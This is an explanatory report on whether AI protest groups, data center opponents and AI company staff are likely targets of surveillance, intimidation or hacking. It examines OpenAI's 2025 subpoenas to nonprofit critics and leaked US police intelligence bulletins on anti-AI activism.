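# Are campaigners against AI development and AI company employees likely targets of surveillance, intimidation or hacking?

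## Who might be targeted, by whom, and what counts as evidence

Since 2023, people in many countries have organized to stop, slow or regulate the development of artificial intelligence (AI), while the companies that build it have grown into some of the world's largest businesses. When the AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its offices, IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). Both the demonstrators and the company's employees could face surveillance, threats or hacking, though usually from different sources and for different reasons.

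In this report, "campaigners" means people who organize publicly to stop, slow or regulate AI development, including residents who oppose a data center near their homes. "AI company employees" means everyone who works for a developer of leading AI models, from the chief executive to the receptionist.

### Campaigners

The best-known campaign groups fear that AI could cause human extinction. They expect companies to build AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking, and they doubt anyone will be able to control it.

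PauseAI wants a halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can prove them safe. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Two of its organizers, da Rui and Fournes, say in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that it has a presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters, and has operated on less than $600,000 since it began. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership.

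PauseAI forbids illegal protest. By its account, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break that rule. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by the AI politics newsletter Transformer, calls Stop AI the most radical of the groups. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and police arrested three of them there in February 2025. Stop AI demands a permanent international ban and describes its methods as nonviolent.

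ControlAI runs advertising campaigns and lobbies legislators, but holds no demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

In 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) on two policy nonprofits, Encode and The Midas Project. Encode lobbies for AI safety laws in the United States, and The Midas Project checks whether AI companies keep their public promises.

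Newer organizations have widened the movement. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and on October 20 it held a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses, as KQED reported in *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists partners including National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen, neither of which exists to campaign about AI. Not everyone in the movement opposes the technology itself, and PauseAI supporters have publicly objected to the label "anti-AI".

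Protests against AI development are still small. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office for the October walkout, few enough for anyone to photograph and name them all in an afternoon. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI's largest rally, by the group's own description, drew around 1,000 people in London on November 21, 2026.

Local opponents of data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, are far more numerous. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks them across the United States. Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* counted 188 groups by the middle of 2025. Its later counts were 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026, spread over 49 states, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports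 that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

The growth then almost stopped. Data Center Watch counted 843 groups and 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion for April to June 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). "Blocked or delayed" is a loose category, since a project may go ahead a year later, and a developer may also be waiting for a grid connection. Another research firm, Relae, counts only cancellations after community pushback. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that Relae found 16 of these in the third quarter of 2026, worth an estimated $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. By either count, local opposition is costing developers a great deal of money.

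Most of these people worry about electricity bills, water, noise and house prices, and have little in common with PauseAI. In states such as South Carolina and Michigan, many of them are Republicans. Some began organizing when a project was only a rumor. Few would think of themselves as activists against AI, and even fewer would expect to be named in a police document.

### AI company employees, and the experts in between

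An AI company's staff divide into four sorts for this purpose, because each has something different to fear.

Executives are famous and easy to find. In late 2025 an investigator from San Francisco's public defender's office climbed onto a stage to hand OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena to testify at the trial of Stop AI protesters. The investigator was acting lawfully, but an armed attacker might have got as close.

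Most researchers are unknown to the public, but they are valuable targets because they know about training methods and unreleased results. Some also have access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A thief who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

Staff who dissent in public have to think first about their own employer, which controls their salary, shares and reputation in a small industry. Some leave the company before they speak out, or as they do so. Morgan (2026), a writer who spent time with Stop AI's members, quotes an open letter to colleagues by Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic. In it, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril".

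Office and security staff have no valuable secrets and no public profile, but they are the first to meet anyone who comes to the building. Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days in September 2025. He harmed nobody, but a receptionist who arrives to find a stranger at the entrance, or a chain on it, cannot know in advance that nobody will be harmed.

AI policy experts outside the companies are a third group that overlaps with both campaigners and company employees. They work at universities, think tanks and government institutes, and much of the effort to make AI safer has involved them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game", in which people who worry about AI take jobs in laboratories, government and policy research rather than march. Some people do both. Joseph Miller leads PauseAI's British branch while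 studying for a doctorate in AI safety, and David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, founded the campaign group Evitable. Such experts often know what a government is about to do, and China-aligned hackers have sent them phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

### Who might target them, and why

Police want to prevent violence, sabotage and disorder, and to avoid blame for missing a warning. Blocking a door is a crime in many places, so police have good reason to read a group's announcement that it will do so. Their interest becomes a problem when it spreads from people who plan crimes to people who only hold opinions. US police have already written intelligence reports on opponents of AI and of data centers. Claims of foreign funding give police another reason to look into these groups. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a $100 billion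 data center project in Utah, has said that national groups opposing such projects take money from Chinese entities. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence for the claim. Da Rui and Fournes, who have a side in the dispute, accuse parts of the industry of portraying local groups as saboteurs or foreign plants.

Companies want to protect their staff, but also their projects, lawsuits and reputations. The safety concern is serious. A Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference in February 2025 and called the chair of the trust that helps govern Anthropic a "murderer". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, parted ways with a newly hired public engagement director after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risk. A security manager would be negligent to ignore such talk. But AI companies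 also have billions at stake in politics and construction. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, backed a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Information that a security team such as Anthropic's gathers about protesters to keep a building safe would also be useful to colleagues in legal or public relations, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is shared with them.

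Hired investigators offer clients skill, and they also let a client receive a report without asking how the information was obtained. Most of their work is lawful research, but some have passed jobs on to hackers for hire. One such operation targeted American climate campaigners who criticized the oil company ExxonMobil, which denies any involvement.

Foreign intelligence services want technology and advance knowledge of what other governments will do about it, so they are more interested in researchers and policy experts than in most campaigners. A resident fighting a rezoning application in North Carolina has nothing a foreign government needs, unless that government wants to intensify the dispute.

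Lone attackers are the hardest to predict, since they answer to no organization and may want revenge, attention or an end to AI. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack by an activist linked to Stop AI, although the group's members later told Morgan they knew of no specific threat.

### Surveillance, intimidation and hacking

Surveillance means collecting information about particular people or groups over time, openly or covertly. A police analyst who saves a residents' group's Facebook posts every week is conducting surveillance, even though the posts are public. This wide definition also covers Data Center Watch, which follows hundreds of groups and advertises free weekly updates on the "political risks" to projects. Whether surveillance does harm depends on who holds the information, how long they keep it and what they do with it.

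Intimidation means acts that make people afraid to speak or work, whether through violence, threats, legal demands or dismissal, and whether or not fear was the aim. If a company's lawyers demand a three-person nonprofit's private messages and its director stops giving interviews, the demand counts as intimidation even if the lawyers had a sound legal reason to make it. Companies can fairly object that this definition makes them responsible for how easily other people are frightened. But it also applies to protesters, whose blockade counts if it leaves staff afraid to come in, even if it was meant as peaceful theater. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, describes the grassroots groups as very underfunded, and a legal bill that would be trivial for a large company could close one of them.

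Hacking means getting into someone's accounts or devices without permission. Using a stolen password to read a researcher's email is hacking. Sending the researcher a phishing message to get the password is only an attempt.

### How far a threat has gone

Discussion of these dangers tends to slide from "they could" to "they do". Four steps keep the claims apart:

- Possible in principle: someone has the means and a motive, but there is no evidence that anyone has tried.
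- Attempted: someone tried, and either failed or left no sign of having succeeded.
- Successful: the attempt reached its immediate goal, so that the watcher collected the information, the hacker got in, or the target became afraid.
- Common: it happens to a large enough share of the group that an ordinary member should expect it.

The steps fit hacking best. Attempting surveillance is nearly the same as succeeding at it, because anyone who opens a file on a public group has already collected something. Successful intimidation may leave no trace except silence. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" when people give up lawful speech or protest because they fear the consequences.

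Writers claim the "common" step most loosely, since it requires a total as well as a list of cases. If police reports named 40 of the 843 groups that Data Center Watch counted, that would be serious for those 40, but the other 95% would not have been named. A short list of cases doesn't prove safety either. Victims who never notice a break-in never report it, so the public record overrepresents the attempts that somebody caught.

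### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions comes from court records, leaked documents, security firms' reports, job advertisements and personal accounts. This order generally runs from strongest to weakest, but it is a starting point, because each kind of evidence can prove only some things.

Court records are the strongest evidence when someone has admitted the facts under oath or a judge or jury has decided them. Former eBay employees pleaded guilty to harassing a Massachusetts couple over a newsletter about the company, so a report can state the harassment as fact. But court files also contain complaints and indictments, which are one side's accusations. A subpoena proves that a company demanded certain documents, but its motive remains open to argument.

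A leaked document, if genuine, is valuable because it records what an agency or company wrote when it did not expect outsiders to read it, but it is easy to infer too much from one. A police bulletin that mentions a protest group shows that an analyst named the group and that colleagues may have read about it, but not that officers followed anyone or that the threat it describes was real. The person who leaked the document also chose which pages to leak. Documents that an agency releases under a public records law avoid the doubt about authenticity, though officials may have blacked out the most important parts.

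Security firms' reports are the main public source on hacking. Their analysts examine the malicious messages, software and internet addresses used in an attack and compare them with those from earlier attacks. They can usually identify the technique and the target reliably. Identifying the attacker takes more inference, so careful analysts use the term "state-aligned" for hackers who appear to serve a government's interests, usually without proof of who gives the orders. The firms mainly see their own customers' systems, and they sell protection against the attacks they describe.

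The authenticity of a job advertisement is seldom in doubt, because the employer published it. An advertisement for an analyst to monitor activist groups is good evidence that a company wanted this work done and had budgeted for it. But the company may never have filled the post, or may have given the new analyst other duties. Advertisements also tend to list tasks that the person hired may never do.

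Personal accounts vary in strength, from a dated photograph of a man at the front door to a feeling that the phone clicks. People under stress can misread coincidences, and both campaigners and companies gain sympathy by appearing as victims. An account is much stronger when the person can produce the letter, email or device, or when a second witness who has not spoken to the first describes the same thing. Personal accounts should rank higher, however, as evidence of intimidation. A court file can establish what a company's lawyers demanded, but only the people who received the demand can say whether it frightened them.

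## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in 2025

In the summer and fall of 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas for documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The company was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and it said it wanted to know whether Musk or another rival was secretly paying its critics. Several recipients said OpenAI was trying to frighten them. An OpenAI executive has published the text of two of the subpoenas, so there is little doubt about what the company asked for, but its reasons for asking for so much are disputed.

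### How a subpoena reaches someone outside a lawsuit

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from outsiders as well as from its opponent before the trial, during a stage called discovery. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer for either side may issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. Any adult who is not a party to the case may deliver it, though lawyers usually hire a professional, called a process server.

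A recipient who thinks a subpoena demands too much can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and then withhold the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order for them. The recipient can also ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena, and the judge must cancel or narrow one that imposes an undue burden. The parties to the lawsuit can object too, mainly to protect their own confidential information. But a court can punish a recipient who ignores a subpoena, so even a tiny organization needs a lawyer to read it.

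*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, who expected the nonprofits to run up equally large legal fees whether they answered the subpoenas or moved to quash them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

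### Musk's lawsuit and the search for his allies

Musk helped launch OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and pledged $1 billion in donations, according to OpenAI's *Counterclaims* (2025). By the company's account, he fell out with the other founders when they refused his demands for control. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. His unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI in February 2025 would have blocked its conversion into a for-profit company.

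In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a long campaign of harassment. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025) reports that in August Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss them. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for people who had helped Musk.

OpenAI also had grounds to think Musk was recruiting allies. *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes text messages from February 2025 in which Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta made a bid or signed a letter of intent. Musk's request probably explains why the subpoenas name Zuckerberg.

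An early target was the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which supported a California bill that could have hindered OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI tried to subpoena the coalition, then complained to the state's political ethics regulator that it had broken lobbying law and had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), which summarizes a Politico report.

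Some of OpenAI's leads were weak. It called Jeffrey Gardner, a New York man who tutors people for the law school admission test, a "prop" hiding the identity of one of its opponents. A company named Tesla Place, LLC owned the house he lived in. According to Gizmodo, Gardner explained that he used to live on a street called Tesla Place.

Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Calvin in early August, one for Encode and one for him personally. Calvin was 29, and Encode had three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with the papers as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

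On August 19 another man knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. Johnston was away in California, and his roommate texted him about it. The man was a process server from a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations, and Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email. Landymore's article about the visit, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, has a more alarming title than its contents support. Johnston described a demand for documents, which he found "a bit scary", but no threat of violence.

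The other recipients that had come forward by October were the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the institute's president, Max Tegmark.

### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted the list of requests to Encode so that people could judge for themselves. *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary by the blogger thezvi, reproduces all nine requests.

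Five of them concern Musk and his supposed associates. OpenAI wanted to know whether he had helped found Encode, given it money, coordinated with it or had a hand in an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring. A sixth concerns attempts to buy OpenAI, which were part of the dispute with Musk. The other three have no such limit:

- the name of every funder of Encode, with the date and amount of each contribution
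- every document and message about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it
- every document and message about SB 53, or its potential impact on OpenAI.

SB 53 is a California law that makes developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It was still a bill, and Encode was lobbying for it, when the deputy came to Calvin's door. Calvin said the requests covered his private texts and emails with state legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

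Johnston said that he would in practice have had to list every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. He had particular reason to worry about naming former employees, because The Midas Project had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff. If he had complied in full, OpenAI could have learned which of them had talked. Those people had no lawyer in the matter and may not have known about the subpoena.

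OpenAI reportedly asked LASST about two other California bills: SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred the restructuring.

According to Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, three recipients (LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō) had taken no part in the Musk case. Page is not neutral, since he had campaigned with several of the groups against the restructuring. Encode had filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the judge on a legal question without joining either side. Page called it "highly unusual" to subpoena a nonprofit for filing one, and noted that Delaware's attorney general had also done so.

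### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon found it odd that Encode, an AI safety group, had filed a brief siding with Musk, and said it had not fully disclosed its funding. He said OpenAI therefore wanted to find out whether Encode was working with someone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, likewise described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest.

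According to an article reposted on MEXC, Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. This is a weaker connection than a grant from Musk himself, and Calvin says Encode has never spoken to him, but a competent lawyer for OpenAI would still have wanted to ask about it. Even Page accepted that the harassment claims entitled OpenAI to relevant information about Musk from third parties, if it kept its requests narrow and had good grounds for them.

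OpenAI's grounds were weaker for The Midas Project. Kwon called it "suddenly newly formed" and said it had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston replied that he had founded it 19 months earlier, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had publicly criticized Musk's AI company, xAI. The group therefore dates from early 2024, the year Musk sued, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing, but that proves very little. The theory that Musk secretly funded the group, like the claim that China funds opponents of data centers, rests on the fact that a rival would benefit.

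Kwon has the stronger general argument about the deputy. He said that deputies often work part-time as process servers, that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual vendor, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin remembers being so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Whether or not someone called, delivery in person is ordinary. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in the same lawsuit, Musk's side tried 11 times to hand a subpoena to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a judge let them use Federal Express.

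Sam Altman was served more publicly than Calvin, receiving a subpoena on stage in the Stop AI case. But Altman runs a company with security guards and a legal department, and the defense wanted his testimony, not the names of everyone he had talked to about a law. Being served unexpectedly is unpleasant, but it is weak evidence on its own that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

### Did the demands fit the explanation?

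The scope is harder for OpenAI to defend. Kwon said that a request for "all" documents is standard opening language, which lawyers then negotiate down. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for documents about SB 53. The request mentions Musk's possible involvement with the bill only as one example of what OpenAI wanted. A lawyer who cared only about Musk could have asked for just that part.

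Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her organization had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. That assurance was not sworn evidence, but the subpoena asked for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. Bell called it a "fishing expedition".

The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired very aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, without any plan to harass its critics. This is a plausible explanation for what happened in August, but Kwon defended the requests in October when he could have disowned them.

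The timing of the subpoenas supports the critics' case less than they suggest. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin during negotiations over SB 53, and it had a stake in the outcome. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI urged the governor's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin said this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from much of the law. Kwon said OpenAI never opposed the bill and had only offered comments to align it with other standards.

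Johnston pointed to a different deadline, the upcoming decision by the attorneys general of California and Delaware on whether to challenge the restructuring. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted to "bury us in paperwork" in the weeks before it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Neither attorney general objected in the end, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

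But August was also a busy month for discovery in the Musk case. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI from obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025) reports that OpenAI was fighting Musk over documents about his takeover bid and insisted that its requests in that dispute were targeted. Kwon said discovery had closed by mid-October. OpenAI might have sent its subpoenas in the same weeks even if it had no interest in SB 53.

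### What the court said, and what OpenAI learned

Calvin says that a magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, "chastised" OpenAI over its conduct in discovery. The judge had allowed the company to look into Musk's bid and his past plans for OpenAI, but reconsidered in August, citing the scope of what OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that later that month the judge blocked further discovery about the bid and any role Meta had played in it, and said the subject must wait.

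This supports the view that OpenAI's lawyers were overreaching. However, the judge was ruling on Musk's bid and Meta, and the question of whether Encode had to hand over its messages about SB 53 seems never to have reached a judge. Encode objected in writing and gave OpenAI no documents, and Calvin says the company never replied. Kwon says the lawyers on both sides had civil exchanges, in which Encode's counsel denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. Either way, OpenAI let the matter drop, perhaps because it decided the documents weren't worth a fight, or because the demand had already achieved what OpenAI wanted. Calvin's claim that OpenAI "had no legal right" to his messages is therefore still his opinion, though a well-informed one.

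OpenAI learned very little from the two groups whose responses are best known. Johnston also did not hand over everything it had asked for, and Kwon complained that most of the company's questions were still unanswered. No public evidence has emerged that Musk funded Encode or The Midas Project. The proof that Musk had sought a powerful ally came from his texts with Zuckerberg, which involved no nonprofit.

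OpenAI also didn't need the documents to win. *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, a jury found Musk had waited too long to sue, a question unrelated to who paid for the company's critics. Musk's lawyers began preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026), so more information may still come out.

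On this evidence, OpenAI had a legitimate question about Musk, but it also demanded much more information, which would have revealed whom its opponents talked to and who funded them. It is unproven whether anyone at the company intended to scare them.

### What the demands cost the recipients

The subpoenas count as intimidation under the definition given earlier, which does not depend on intent. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. His colleague Sunny Gandhi said it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you".

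The most lasting harm on record is to The Midas Project's ability to get insurance. Johnston tried to buy cover for legal costs after the subpoenas arrived, and he says every insurer he approached turned him down, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The account is his alone, but it is plausible, since few insurers want a customer who is already in a legal fight with a very rich company. This could have happened without OpenAI planning it. An uninsured watchdog has to think harder before publishing another accusation, because it would have to pay its own lawyers if the company sued.

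The demands did not silence either man. Calvin held back most of his story until the governor had signed SB 53 at the end of September, but he says he did so to keep attention on the bill. When he published it in October, it spread widely and drew a lot of criticism of OpenAI, including from Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Johnston also kept campaigning, though he said the pressure might have worked if he had been a little less experienced.

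The subpoenas' effect on people who never received one is harder to know. A former OpenAI employee who was considering talking to The Midas Project now knows that the company has asked for a record of such conversations. If that person decides to say nothing, Johnston will probably never find out.

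## US police intelligence reports on opponents of AI and data centers

In May and June 2026, journalists published leaked reports in which US police and federal analysts treated opposition to AI and data centers as a possible source of terrorism. The leaks are good evidence that analysts collected opponents' public posts and shared them around the country, but much weaker evidence that police have acted against anyone as a result. People whose posts end up in a police intelligence report usually never find out, unlike the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, which knew who wanted their documents.

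### How fusion centers and suspicious activity reports work

A fusion center is an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence on threats. Fusion centers spread after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the United States now has roughly 80. Their staff collect tips from police and the public, read public sources such as news and social media, and write bulletins for other agencies.

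Many of the tips arrive as suspicious activity reports. For example, a guard might call the police about a man photographing the transformers behind a data center at night. The officer who takes the call may write a report if the man's behavior is "reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning" for terrorism or another crime, the federal standard described in *Ninth Circuit Upholds the Standard for Use of Terrorist-Related Information* (2019). A supervisor reviews the report. An investigator or analyst with counterterrorism training then decides whether it should go further, according to the government's *Privacy, Civil Rights, and Civil Liberties Analysis and Recommendations Report*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses a separate name for reports that this review finds have a potential link to terrorism.

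The standard also restricts reporting on activities that the First Amendment generally protects, such as protest. In a memo on a revised version, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2009) told agencies not to report these activities unless specific facts made them suspect a crime associated with terrorism.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) thinks this protection is too weak. Its *More About Suspicious Activity Reporting* points out that officers can file a report without the "reasonable suspicion" of a crime that they normally need to stop someone. The FBI adopted an even looser test, which covers behavior that "may be indicative" of planning. The ACLU says these standards have led to stops and arrests based only on protected activity. The ACLU's *Gill v. DOJ* describes a lawsuit the group helped bring for five US citizens whose details had gone into counterterrorism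 databases after they did something lawful. They lost in 2019, when a federal appeals court upheld the standard.

None of this does much to limit what analysts can put in a bulletin. A suspicious activity report concerns something a particular person did, while a bulletin is an analyst's general assessment of a threat. The Department of Justice's *Information Sharing Environment-Suspicious Activity Reporting (ISE-SAR) Functional Standard* (2023) covers only the process for those reports. Fusion centers have their own privacy policies, but an analyst can apparently include a Facebook meme in a bulletin without showing that whoever posted it was planning anything.

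### The Philadelphia bulletin

The clearest example is an assessment by the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Its analysts appear to have finished it on December 4, 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media*, the assessment took up about three pages of a 13-page bulletin, and the pages after it seem to come from an agency in Oregon. The newspaper could not independently verify the document. A police spokesperson, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss it but defended such assessments in general, which he probably would not have done if the document were forged.

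The analysts judged that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" data centers. They had "medium confidence" that centers in the region could face physical or cyber threats. They drew on online news articles, one journal article and DHS reports based on open material. They did not mention an informant, an intercepted message or a suspicious activity report.

The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, which made the document public, describes the posts the analysts relied on. One unnamed internet user wanted to "burn down" data centers. An unsigned post on the blog Philly Anti-Capitalist called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The post named no target and ended with "ATTACK! ATTACK! ATTACK!" and a cartoon of an old computer stuck with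 arrows.

A meme shared by a local Facebook account came closer to a threat. Its author felt "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure", and according to the analysts, commenters had discussed a proposed Amazon data center near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". The Intercept found the same meme elsewhere with no mention of a particular building, so the meme itself is worthless as evidence. But an officer who read the comments would have been right to find out whether the commenters were joking.

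The analysts also drew on a DHS report about an image board where users had discussed attacking data centers with magnets, explosives or an electromagnetic pulse. They listed methods discussed online, from hoax calls and arson to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Talk of arson deserves some attention because anyone can buy gasoline. The analysts made the threat sound graver by mentioning nuclear material in the same sentence, but they gave no sign that anyone could carry out such an attack.

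They admitted that they knew of no specific plan to attack a data center in or around Philadelphia. This fits the rest of the document, since Berwick is some 90 miles from the city. But they told police to watch for signs of a rising threat around three newly proposed data centers. These signs included small acts of vandalism, "more disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls to boycott or protest against data centers, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills".

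Vandalism is a crime and belongs on such a list. The other indicators are lawful, or mostly so, and are poor predictors of an attack. A useful warning sign has to be much more common when an attack is coming than when it isn't. Suppose analysts would find complaints about electricity bills in 95 of every 100 regions where someone was about to attack a data center, and in 90 of every 100 where nobody was. Finding complaints would then multiply the odds of an attack by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If someone had scouted a site's fences in 20 of every 100 regions where an attack was coming, and in 1 of every 100 where none was, evidence of scouting would multiply the odds by 20. These figures are invented, but the first pair can't be far wrong. A Gallup poll cited by The Intercept found that seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center as a neighbor. If the Philadelphia area is typical,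 more than three million adults there share that view.

Gripp said that the center's assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not describe lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. He said its officers routinely analyze public information to protect infrastructure, events and communities, and that they respect the right to peaceful advocacy. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, replied that the analysts were treating opposition to companies as "a breeding ground for terrorism". He thought they might be exaggerating a threat that did not exist.

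Later events support the police better than Gripp's argument did. On April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor in Indianapolis who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson was at home but was not hurt, according to *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) by ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence. Later that month, federal prosecutors charged a man over an attack on Sam Altman's home. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) found that local officials were facing threats as opposition spread. Hetznecker's suggestion that there may be no threat therefore looks wrong for the country as a whole, and the Philadelphia analysts deserve some credit for expecting violence four months before it happened. However, they expected it at data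 centers, while the Indianapolis shooting was at a politician's home, and nothing in their list of indicators would have helped anyone protect him.

### WIRED's documents and the "anti-tech extremism" label

Shortly before the Philadelphia bulletin became public, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes them as evidence that agencies are turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists". The page count is a poor measure of how many people the agencies have watched. Ten of the Philadelphia bulletin's 13 pages did not concern the city's data centers.

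Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* notes that one of the reports, on "anti-tech violent extremist activity", came from New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* says the bureau warned that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centers. It also quotes critics who fear that such warnings will lead to the criminalization of peaceful opposition.

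The New York analysts supported their case with the Zizians, a small group around a blogger named Jack LaSota, known online as Ziz. Its members came out of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where fear of advanced AI is common, and held extreme views on veganism and other subjects. Investigators have linked the group to the killings of a landlord in California, a member's parents in Pennsylvania and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. None of the victims worked on AI. The landlord had been in a dispute with his tenants, and the agent died in a shootout after a traffic stop. The case is relevant to research on how people worried about AI might become violent, because it shows that a group with apocalyptic beliefs about AI can turn deadly, but it is hardly evidence that people who march against data centers will.

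Interest in the subject extends well beyond the Philadelphia office. WIRED's documents also include reports from fusion centers in western Pennsylvania and northern Virginia. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, so part of an intelligence office's job there is to consider how someone might attack one. The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, have circulated a similar warning, according to The Intercept.

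The label comes partly from scholars. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal of the US military academy at West Point, builds on Mauro Lubrano's work on anti-technology extremism. It argues that AI may create the conditions for political violence by disrupting jobs, institutions and daily life, whether or not violent people use AI themselves. This is a reasonable account of what might cause violence, but police cannot use it to tell which angry residents are dangerous.

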